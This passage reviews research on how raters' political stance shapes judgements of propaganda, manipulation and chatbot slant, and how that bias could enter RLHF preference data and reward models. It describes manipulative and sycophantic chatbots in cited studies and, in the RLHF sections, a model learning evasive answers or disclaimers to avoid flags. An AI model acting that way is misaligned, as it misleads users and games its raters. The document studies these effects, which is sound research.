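Propaganda researchers often ask annotators to name a technique instead of giving one overall verdict. For a 2019 dataset, Giovanni Da San Martino and his co-authors had professional annotators mark passages in news articles with 18 techniques, such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. Two annotators worked on each article separately, then settled their differences with a third person. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a statistic that also accounts for whether the annotators marked the same stretch of text.

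Settling differences between annotators makes the final labels more consistent, but it also removes the disagreements that would show whether annotators' stances affected their labels. The project also wasn't designed to compare left-wing and right-wing annotators.

MentalManip, a dataset from 2024, was not either. Three annotators labelled each dialogue for manipulation and for techniques such as shaming or playing the victim. The dialogues come from film scripts, where stance matters less. Annotators may side with a husband or wife, but they seldom have a settled opinion on what the couple are arguing about. Good agreement on film dialogue is therefore weak evidence that annotators would agree about campaign leaflets.

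Newer research on chatbots uses similar lists. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that labels 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Among 488 people who asked a manipulative chatbot for advice, those who saw the warnings shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim. Naming techniques can therefore help users, but in the pilot study, at least, they discussed topics they felt unsure about, so they had few firm views to defend.

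A decision flowchart that breaks a technique into small questions could further reduce the influence of stance. For an appeal to fear, the annotator might first decide whether the text describes a danger to the reader's family, then whether it uses that danger as a reason to vote a certain way. Annotators on both sides would presumably answer yes to both questions for both police-camera leaflets. But, as with Google DeepMind's list of cues, stance could still affect any question that depends on the facts, such as whether the text exaggerates the danger.

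*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Better guidelines can resolve disagreement that comes from overlapping categories or a badly designed task, but not disagreement that comes from who the annotators are. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* loosely fits this, since annotators' party made no significant difference on the more factual question of whether somebody was vaccinated.

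The media-bias experiment by Wessel and colleagues offers some indirect evidence of how much a better manual can help. They randomly gave raters either a short definition or a longer one with more explanation and examples. The longer definition raised agreement only from 0.35 to 0.40. Changing the subject of the definition mattered much more. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels.

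A narrow definition doesn't guarantee agreement. All the definitions of linguistic bias named a specific mechanism, but agreement under them was only 0.17, compared with 0.56 for political bias. So "loaded language" may not be easier to label consistently than "manipulative", even though it sounds more precise.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether technique labels or flowcharts shrink the stance gap. In a simple test, researchers would recruit supporters and opponents of the cameras, show each person one of the two leaflets, and randomly give them either a flowchart or a single question about manipulation. If people flag about 40% of leaflets and the flowchart cuts the average gap from 20 points to 10, the test would need roughly 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

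There is some evidence for another remedy, which is to ask raters how they think other people would judge a text. In *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024), 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judged whether statements were arguments and then predicted other people's judgements. The two parties differed consistently less in their predictions than in their own judgements. This could help with ratings of manipulation, but greater agreement wouldn't necessarily make the ratings accurate. If most people miss a subtle tactic, ratings that correctly predict their judgements will miss it too.

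### Agreement on which hate speech to remove

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that partisans can apply similar standards. In this survey experiment, run in December 2023, 3,357 Americans imagined running a social media platform and decided what to do about hateful posts. The researchers randomly varied which group the posts attacked, how severe they were, and the writer's party and occupation.

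Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to remove posts that attacked Black or Jewish people than posts that attacked white people, and both removed more posts as the language became more severe. Neither party was harsher on posts by the other side. The main difference between the parties was that Democrats, but not Republicans, prioritized removing posts against Palestinians over posts against white people.

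Democrats were still mostly 10 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to take posts down, including posts by other Democrats. In signal detection terms, they seem to apply a lower criterion to all hate speech, whichever side the speaker is on. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, similarly found that even when Republicans agreed a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. However, Democrats were somewhat inclined to leave up false headlines that helped their own party.

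These participants decided what a platform should do, which is different from labelling a text. A Republican may consider a post just as hateful as a Democrat does but object more to removing it. Solomon and colleagues also described the posts instead of showing their wording, which left participants little to interpret. Few people on either side openly defend hate speech, whereas about half of a campaign leaflet's readers may agree with it.

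Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, found much the same in ten countries. Of 13,475 people who read a post calling its targets "filthy animals", 72% wanted the platform to remove it or suspend the account. It made little difference whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. In most countries, people on the right were less willing to have it removed. But the post did not indicate the attacker's politics, so readers could not be more lenient towards their own side.

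Political favouritism did appear when people rated hatefulness itself. In a 2019 study reported in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed mock social media posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans. The Americans were more tolerant of hateful posts from their own ideological camp and more sensitive to attacks on it. Across both countries, the predicted ratings of left-wing and right-wing raters for the same post differed by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was not significant among the Germans alone.

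The post's severity mattered far more. Ratings differed by 42 points between moderately discriminatory posts and extremely violent ones, such as calls to kill people. Campaign leaflets and chatbot answers are rarely that clear-cut. If party names change coders' answers mostly on ambiguous sentences, a rater's own stance probably also matters more in judging whether a borderline message is manipulative than in judging whether a death threat is hateful.

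## Republicans and Democrats rating chatbot answers for slant

In the largest study of how partisans judge chatbot answers, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked raters about political slant, not manipulation. In 2025 they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 assessments of the answers. Harrison (2025) explains in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the researchers wanted answers like those ordinary users get, which political quizzes for chatbots don't provide.

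### Comparing two answers at a time

The questions named both options, such as whether the federal minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level", which Shibu (2025) quotes in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. Respondents compared two models' answers without seeing the models' names. According to Grimmer, in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then said in which direction any bias leaned.

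Asking raters to compare two answers partly corrects for differences in how harsh they are, since even someone who finds bias everywhere has to say which answer is worse. But the options "both" and "neither" make the result depend again on how readily a rater sees bias.

The researchers averaged these assessments into a slant score for each model, with negative numbers indicating a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. If a left slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and a right slant as 1, which is the simplest coding, then −0.17 means that "left" verdicts outnumbered "right" ones by 17 percentage points. The verdicts could have been 30% left and 13% right, or 17% left and none right. Likewise, a score near zero could mean that nobody sees a slant, or that each side thinks the answer favours the other, as in the hostile media effect.

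Respondents saw a left slant in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. For Gemini, they saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. If the assessments were spread evenly, each model got about 250 per question, for a margin of error of nearly 0.1. Gemini's answers on some of those 21 topics may therefore have a slant too small to detect.

### What the parties share and where they differ

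On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They also saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

The difference between the counts of eight and seven means little. Harrison also reports that, on average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but the counts can only be right if both parties saw a slant in at least one of those models. The counts therefore probably include slants too small to be statistically significant.

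Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of ratings that gives better evidence of a party difference. The round covered the major models available by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in all five models, but Democrats still saw a left slant in three.

Suppose Republicans give a model −0.22 and Democrats give it −0.12. The shared perception is the average, −0.17, and each party differs from it by 0.05, half the gap between them. When both parties place a model to the left of neutral, the shared perception is always larger than either party's difference from it. This was the case for three of the five models. For the other two, the parties' differences were at least as large as the shared perception. Hall says the parties agree "more than you might expect". The researchers have published their data, so anyone can calculate the shared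 perception and each party's difference from it for each model.

Where the two parties' ratings agree, they probably reflect something in the answers. The answers were anonymous, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, so respondents couldn't judge them by the company's reputation. Both parties rated the models from Elon Musk's company xAI as the second most left-leaning, and in the later round its model Grok was rated the most left-leaning. Respondents judging by Musk's politics would have been unlikely to give those ratings.

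### Different numbers or different perceptions

Republicans might see more left slant simply because they choose more extreme answers. Alternatively, their idea of a neutral answer might be further to the right. When nearly all the models lean left, both explanations predict the same result. They come apart only for answers that lean right, as these invented scores show:

| | Democrats | Republicans, if they use more extreme answers | Republicans, if their neutral point is further right |
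|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning answer | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Right-leaning answer | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 |

There were some right-leaning answers. Amazon's model Nova, for example, gave one on the death penalty that respondents scored as fairly right-slanted.

Researchers can also measure directly how people use a scale, by having everyone rate the same few example texts, known as anchoring vignettes. The usual model is

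rating = a + b × perceived slant,

where a and b describe how a particular rater uses the scale. Suppose the researchers place two example texts at −1 and +1. A rater who marks them −2 and +2 uses numbers twice as large (a = 0, b = 2), so if she gives a chatbot's answer −1, her perceived slant is −0.5. Another rater marks the examples −1 and +1 and gives the chatbot −0.5. The two raters have seen the same slant. If he had given it 0, they would really have perceived it differently.

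Stephen Jessee used such vignettes in 2021 to study how Americans rate the ideology of politicians and parties. According to the summary *Survey Scales Don't Explain Ideology Gaps*, most of the variation came from differences in perception rather than in how people used the scale. Democrats and Republicans disagreed strongly about Democratic politicians, but not significantly about Republican ones. If the same is true of chatbots, the party gap mostly reflects real differences in how partisans perceive the answers, and it would be largest for left-leaning answers.

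The method assumes that everyone perceives the example texts alike. If the examples are about gun control, Republicans may see even a balanced one as left-leaning. The correction will then wrongly treat this difference in perception as a difference in how raters use the scale, and remove it. Examples about a topic that doesn't divide the parties, such as whether to close a street to cars, would be safer.

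### Facts that look like slant

An accurate answer can seem slanted to somebody who has the facts wrong, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe this explains their results. They argue that their topics mostly involve conflicts of values, which facts can't settle, and that Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant on many of them.

The argument about values fits the death penalty well. An answer from one of Alibaba's models was that the US should abolish it because this "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. A reader can find that one-sided without being wrong about any fact. But a good answer about tariffs or the minimum wage has to cover prices and jobs, and many Americans disagree with economists about these. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,414 Americans about six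 claims that most academic economists reject, including one about trade deficits and one about buying American. Of the respondents, 93% believed at least one of the claims.

The agreement between the parties is weaker evidence than it looks, because Democrats and Republicans can share a misconception. A Democrat may also call an accurate answer left-leaning just because it sounds like something Democrats say. Hall told Harrison that users might perceive a just-the-facts tone as bias, and that the team planned to try questions where the facts are clear. If the party gap were much larger on those questions than on the death penalty, different factual beliefs would probably explain a good part of it.

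### Neutral answers and agreeable ones

The researchers also told the models to answer neutrally. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "sides", and respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Republicans had seen more slant to begin with, so their ratings had more room to fall. Still, the change shows that they were responding to the text and not just complaining about AI. As with the rewritten MSNBC headlines, a more hedged answer also gives people less to disagree with.

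Hall reports in his essay that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to unslanted answers than to slanted ones, even those slanted their own way. He concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers rather than ones that echo their views. But his conclusion depends on people noticing a slant in their own favour. A Republican who considers a mildly conservative answer fair will call it unslanted, and her high rating will look like a preference for neutrality. This problem would be serious if the researchers classified answers by each rater's own judgment of slant, and smaller if they used the average judgment.

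There is experimental evidence that people make this mistake. Steve Rathje and his co-authors asked participants for their views on gun control, then randomly assigned them an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their views or one that challenged them (Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes the design). The resulting paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports that people viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, even though the agreeing chatbots had made people's views more extreme by presenting facts one-sidedly.

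Random assignment rules out the possibility that one group was simply more suspicious, which makes this the closest chatbot evidence to a crossover design. However, a chatbot told to challenge people may also have been more abrasive.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found no such difference. When participants described their conversation in their own words, 7% of those with a sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those with a non-sycophantic one described the chatbot as objective or unbiased. This is a weaker test, because it counts only people who brought the subject up, and a chatbot that doesn't flatter people doesn't necessarily disagree with them.

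People's choices also cast some doubt on whether they prefer neutral chatbots. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) chose a chatbot to check headlines, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

### Newer models

The models in the 2025 study are obsolete. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested newer ones by recording which side's arguments each answer contained. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the results:

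| | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Gemini are at the same ends of the range as in the 2025 ratings, although this test counted arguments instead of asking partisans for their impressions. This is some further evidence that the partisans' shared perception reflected the text. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* also reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of cases, so DeepSeek no longer looks neutral. Grok has changed too, and a third of its answers are now purely right-leaning.

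The contrast was starker in October 2026, when researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. An audit of ChatGPT just before the election found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice (Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026)).

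For that audit, 160 Americans asked questions in their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift is small, but it means Democrats and Republicans who rate their own chatbots are rating different text. If each side gets answers slightly closer to its own views, complaints of bias could fall even as individual answers become more slanted.

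None of these 2026 tests had Republicans and Democrats rate the same answers. The audit used two AI models as judges, and Hall warns in the essay that AI ratings of slant often differ from people's. Grok and GPT now lean opposite ways, at least when forced to choose, so researchers could test whether Democrats see more slant in Grok's answers than Republicans do.

### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

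DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people believe that a chatbot favours the other party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans who held one of the economic misconceptions discussed it with GPT-4.1, which had three turns to persuade them of the economists' view. Before the conversation, a computer randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- no warning
- a general warning that AI can be biased
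- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views
- the same partisan warning, with facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the partisan warning, which made the chatbot 23% less persuasive (plausible range 9–35%), and by 0.86 points after the version with Altman, which made it 28% less persuasive (plausible range 16–40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. The general warning made almost no difference. People seem to mind a bias against their own side much more than the possibility that a chatbot is biased in some way.

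Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read one that it leaned right. The warnings' effects did not differ significantly between the parties. The researchers used only true statements about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has donated to Democrats and also gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each warning left out the facts that pointed the other way.

After the stronger warning, people wrote and argued more but weren't more dismissive. This resembles the search for objections that Edwards and Smith described. DiGiuseppe and Robison see it as a sign of motivated reasoning in defence of a party. But the warnings worked whether or not the misconception matched the party's position, and they worked no better on strong partisans. Someone who hears that an adviser favours the other side also has a good reason to question the advice.

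Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After the partisan warnings, this difference was no longer significant. So some of the party gap in slant ratings may come from what Republicans have already heard about "woke AI". Hiding the company names doesn't prevent this if raters know that an AI wrote both answers.

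### From slant to manipulation

A slanted answer, like a biased news report, isn't necessarily manipulative, and an answer with a neutral tone can still steer readers by what it emphasises. The personalised ChatGPT answers seem to have been slanted through emphasis, since the audit found no substantial difference in their tone or sources.

Asking users whether they liked a conversation is no substitute either. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that users give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or lead them to act against their values than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

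Some researchers have asked questions that bear more closely on manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who had talked to a manipulative chatbot said what they thought it was trying to achieve before they learned its hidden aim. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people said goodbye to a chatbot, which in some versions pressed them to stay, and then rated how they had felt right after its reply. Asking promptly about one specific message is sensible because people remember chats poorly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of participants who had seen no AI label later said they had seen one.

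None of these studies compared users who agreed with the chatbot with users who disagreed. Akbulut and colleagues already collect most of the data needed for that comparison. Their 10,101 participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, and those in the chatbot groups then talked to a model instructed to argue for one side. Asking them whether the model had tried to bypass their reasoning would be enough to compare how often those who agreed and those who disagreed saw manipulation. Measuring opinion change couldn't replace that question, because the frequency of the model's manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how far people changed their minds.

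Even that design couldn't separate dislike of a conclusion from dislike of the party behind it. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers asked about satisfaction and feelings towards each party, but not about manipulation. If they had, and about 30% of participants had called the chatbot manipulative, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points between participants the chatbot agreed with and those it disagreed with.

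## Effects on preference data and red-teaming labels

AI companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score answers from these choices, called preference data, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Raters also label the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output such as manipulation. If raters flag manipulation more readily in answers they disagree with, both kinds of data could pass that bias on to the chatbot.

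Nobody seems to have tested how a stance gap in manipulation ratings affects a model trained on them. Researchers have observed some of the steps from biased ratings to a changed model for other kinds of rating, but for manipulation one can only calculate the effect from assumptions. Similarly, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions raters work under could distort their choices, but presents this as a plausible claim for others to test.

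### What a majority vote does to the gap

Suppose 70% of a company's raters lean towards side A of an issue and 30% towards side B. As in the signal detection example, they wrongly flag 10% of innocent answers whose conclusion they accept and 25% of those whose conclusion they reject. The chance that a random rater flags an innocent answer is then

for A: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%

for B: 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10% = 20.5%.

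Both camps are equally biased, so the 6-point difference comes entirely from the makeup of the pool.

Many dataset makers collect several labels for each item and keep the majority label. If a random rater flags an answer with probability p, the probability that at least two of three independent raters flag it is 3p² − 2p³. The table also covers manipulative answers, using the hit rates from the same example (60% for raters who accept the conclusion and 81% for those who reject it).

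| | One rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent answer for A, wrongly flagged | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| Innocent answer for B, wrongly flagged | 20.5% | 10.9% |
| Manipulative answer for A, missed | 33.7% | 26.4% |
| Manipulative answer for B, missed | 25.3% | 16.0% |

Voting reduces every kind of error, but it raises the ratio between the two false-flag rates from 1.4 to 1.9. A company that checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and might not notice that innocent answers for B are now almost twice as likely as innocent answers for A to be labeled "manipulative".

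The difference between the false-flag rates shrinks slightly, from 6.0 to 5.2 percentage points, but it grows for borderline answers. If 45% of raters would flag an answer for A and 55% would flag a similar one for B, a majority of three raters would flag them 42.5% and 57.5% of the time, so a 10-point gap becomes a 15-point one.

The evidence from real votes is mixed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found that majority labels captured people's opinions well when a post was clearly sexist.

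Only one of these comparisons concerns politics. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well annotators agreed with the combined labels in a sentiment dataset. Average agreement was 0.40 for conservatives, 0.38 for liberals and 0.42 for moderates, and the differences weren't significant. So combining labels by vote doesn't always overrule one political side. But judging whether a text sounds positive seldom means accepting or rejecting a conclusion, and opposite errors could cancel out, as in the Dutch newspaper data.

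### Balanced pools and evasive answers

With equal numbers of raters on each side, 17.5% of raters flag non-manipulative answers for A, and the same share flag those for B. Neither side is then flagged more than the other, but raters still flag more non-manipulative answers on contested topics than on other topics. If raters wrongly flag 10% of non-manipulative answers on topics where nobody has a stance, such as how to bake bread, a majority of three would flag 2.8% of non-manipulative answers about bread and 8.1% of those that argue for A or B.

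A chatbot trained to avoid flags could therefore learn to answer political questions without arguing for anything, even though no rater in this pool had asked for vagueness. Sometimes that would be good, since users may not want a chatbot to take sides. But if someone asks for the best case for police cameras, a vague answer is a failure. This prediction comes from the calculation, and nobody seems to have tested it with manipulation labels.

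### How a stance becomes a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If r is an answer's score, the probability that a rater prefers the answer for A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A's score minus B's score is the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

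Suppose that a rater's stance adds 0.5 to the log-odds in favour of the answer on their own side. When two answers are equally good, raters who lean towards A choose the A answer 62.2% of the time, and those who lean towards B choose it 37.8% of the time. The 70/30 pool as a whole chooses it

0.7 × 62.2% + 0.3 × 37.8% = 54.9%

of the time. An ordinary reward model gets no information about raters' stances, so it can fit this figure only by scoring the A answer higher, by ln(0.549 / 0.451) ≈ 0.20. More comparisons from the same pool don't help. They just make the wrong estimate more precise.

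In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training affects such a difference. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer. The standard training objective favours high rewards and penalises moving far from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

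If answers for A and for B otherwise vary equally in reward, a lead of 0.20 for A multiplies the odds of an A answer by e^(0.2β). A model that originally argued for each side half the time would argue for A 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. So a small tilt in the ratings can become a large one in the chatbot, depending on the company's settings. If the original model almost never argued for one of the sides, training would change the split little.

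Shapira and his co-authors also ran experiments, in which reward gaps favouring agreement were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. Researchers have therefore observed this last step for sycophancy, but not for answers that suit the raters' politics.

The calculation changes if raters write their own prompts, because a prompt often reveals what its writer thinks. The reward model can then learn to favour whichever answer agrees with the user. In the example, the agreeing answer would win 62.2% of comparisons between equally good answers, whichever side the rater is on, for a reward difference of 0.5 instead of 0.20. Balancing the pool of raters wouldn't remove this bias, because raters on both sides reward agreement. The chatbot would then agree with each user's politics instead of favouring side A. Manipulation labels could have the same effect if raters rarely flag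 answers that agree with them.

### What is known about raters' politics

Published papers seldom report their raters' politics. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract how 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025 described their human annotation, covering 2,667 tasks. The researchers checked a smaller set of 72 tasks by hand, and none reported the annotators' political orientation. They recommend reporting it for subjective tasks. Papers that used people to evaluate models also gave less detail about those people than papers creating datasets gave about their annotators.

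A few datasets of offensive language have figures on their annotators' politics. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports them for SBIC, a collection of social media posts labeled for offensiveness and bias. *COBRA Frames* (2023) describes 109 annotators who worked on the harms of offensive statements. Sap and colleagues give figures for the 173 people in their second toxicity study.

| | Liberal | Conservative | Liberals as a share of these two groups |
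|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 63% | 20% | 76% |
| COBRA Frames | 59% | 19% | 75% |
| Sap and colleagues | 54% | 30% | 64% |

A 70/30 pool is therefore realistic for American crowd work, at least on issues that divide people along party lines. Sap and colleagues came closest to balance because they recruited by politics, with two white liberals, two white conservatives and two Black annotators for each post. However, none of these datasets was meant for training chatbots on preferences.

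AI companies publish less about their raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their methods, Anthropic reported that the raters in its early work were all in the US, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. The survey's summary of these figures doesn't mention politics. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers.

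Public preference datasets are somewhat better documented. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the best known of those that describe their raters. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on it, 1,500 people from 75 countries described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, then wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists nine features of PRISM's raters, including age, education, religion and region, but not politics. *Drift* (2025) prints part of one rater's profile, and that part has no field for party or ideology either.

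Researchers could guess some of the PRISM raters' stances from their conversations and descriptions of their values, but asking them would have been more reliable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a newer dataset with at least 10 people's choices on each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to see whether a preference is widely shared or comes from one group.

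### Politics in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

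A mostly liberal pool of raters would produce that result, but the researchers' next experiment makes it weak evidence of rater bias. They trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets on topics such as school science and facts from Wikipedia. About 2% of the examples in one dataset and under 1% in the others were political, and the researchers removed the political examples they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the resulting models still preferred left-leaning statements.

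A reward model can lean left even when no rater has expressed a political preference, and the cause is unknown. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true statements merely resembled left-leaning ones in style by training a simple model that looks only at short sequences of words. It showed a similar pattern on just one of the four datasets. Another possible explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often true, for instance about climate change, but the models trained on truth leaned furthest left on labour unions, and their lean on climate change wasn't unusual. On taxes they preferred the right-leaning statements.

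In later work, however, Elle compared seven reward models with answers from American opinion surveys and found that the models were closest to people from the South with less formal education, which isn't an obviously left-wing group. Both studies tested UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results. The methods also differed. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two statements scored higher, while Elle compared the distribution of scores with the distribution of people's answers across all the options. Elle also found that the seven models ranked demographic groups in a similar order (a correlation of 0.67), so the pattern probably has a cause common to many of them.

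One candidate is the language model on which developers build a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with ones built on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Two companies that start from different language models could therefore use the same ratings and get reward models with different values.

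To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to keep the starting model fixed and change only who does the rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 American and German raters who judged a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers trained copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

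The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). That difference is more than half the 0.083 increase over an untrained model that came from training on emotional-awareness ratings. The two sets of copies didn't differ significantly in toxicity. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to observing every step from raters' politics to a model's behaviour. It shows that such an effect is possible, but the raters judged emotional awareness, not manipulation. It also compared liberals with conservatives as groups, so it can't show whether raters judge a particular answer differently when they agree or disagree with it.

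### Who labels red-teaming results

Red-teaming reports rarely describe their annotators, according to *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project that did describe them. In January 2024, its 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot break a safety rule. When they tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group, such as Black women, members of that group usually labelled the conversation. Medical professionals and fact-checkers labelled conversations in their own fields.

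To see whether this matching mattered, the researchers also gave some of the conversations to outsiders. Group members said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which isn't a significant difference. (The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, but neither fits with 41% in each category.)

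Group members may recognise coded insults that outsiders miss, or they may need less evidence to call something hateful. Weidinger and colleagues favour the view that members bring relevant experience. Their notes on the disagreements give this some support, since members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. But without an agreed answer for each conversation, better detection is hard to tell apart from a lower threshold.

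It isn't obvious which raters should check an answer for political manipulation. One option is to give each answer to people who reject its conclusion, on the grounds that they will look hardest for faults. As in the signal detection example, they would catch more manipulation than people who accept the conclusion, but they would also wrongly flag more innocent answers. This rule would at least treat answers favoring A and answers favoring B the same way.

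In STAR, outsiders seemed more likely than group members to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they decided that a chatbot had not broken a rule. If that holds for political answers, chatbots could avoid flags by adding disclaimers without changing what they argue. But outsiders also seemed more likely to object when a chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, so saying as little as possible wouldn't always prevent flags.

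When two annotators disagreed strongly, STAR gave their written reasons to a third person, who made a separate judgement. These arbitrators tended to weigh both arguments instead of picking a side. This could help with manipulation labels, because a written reason shows whether the annotator objected to a tactic or to the conclusion. However, a third rater from a 70/30 pool is still more likely to lean towards A.

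To study disagreement, *DICES Dataset* (2023) collects more than 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 conversations with chatbots. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes its rater information as covering gender, race and age. Raters judged the chatbots in five areas, including politics, but their own politics isn't among those characteristics. If it were, the many ratings per conversation would have made it easy to find any difference between raters who agreed with a conclusion and those who didn't. *DICES Dataset* says that better ways to tell sincere disagreement from careless rating are still needed.

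### Manipulation evaluations with human raters

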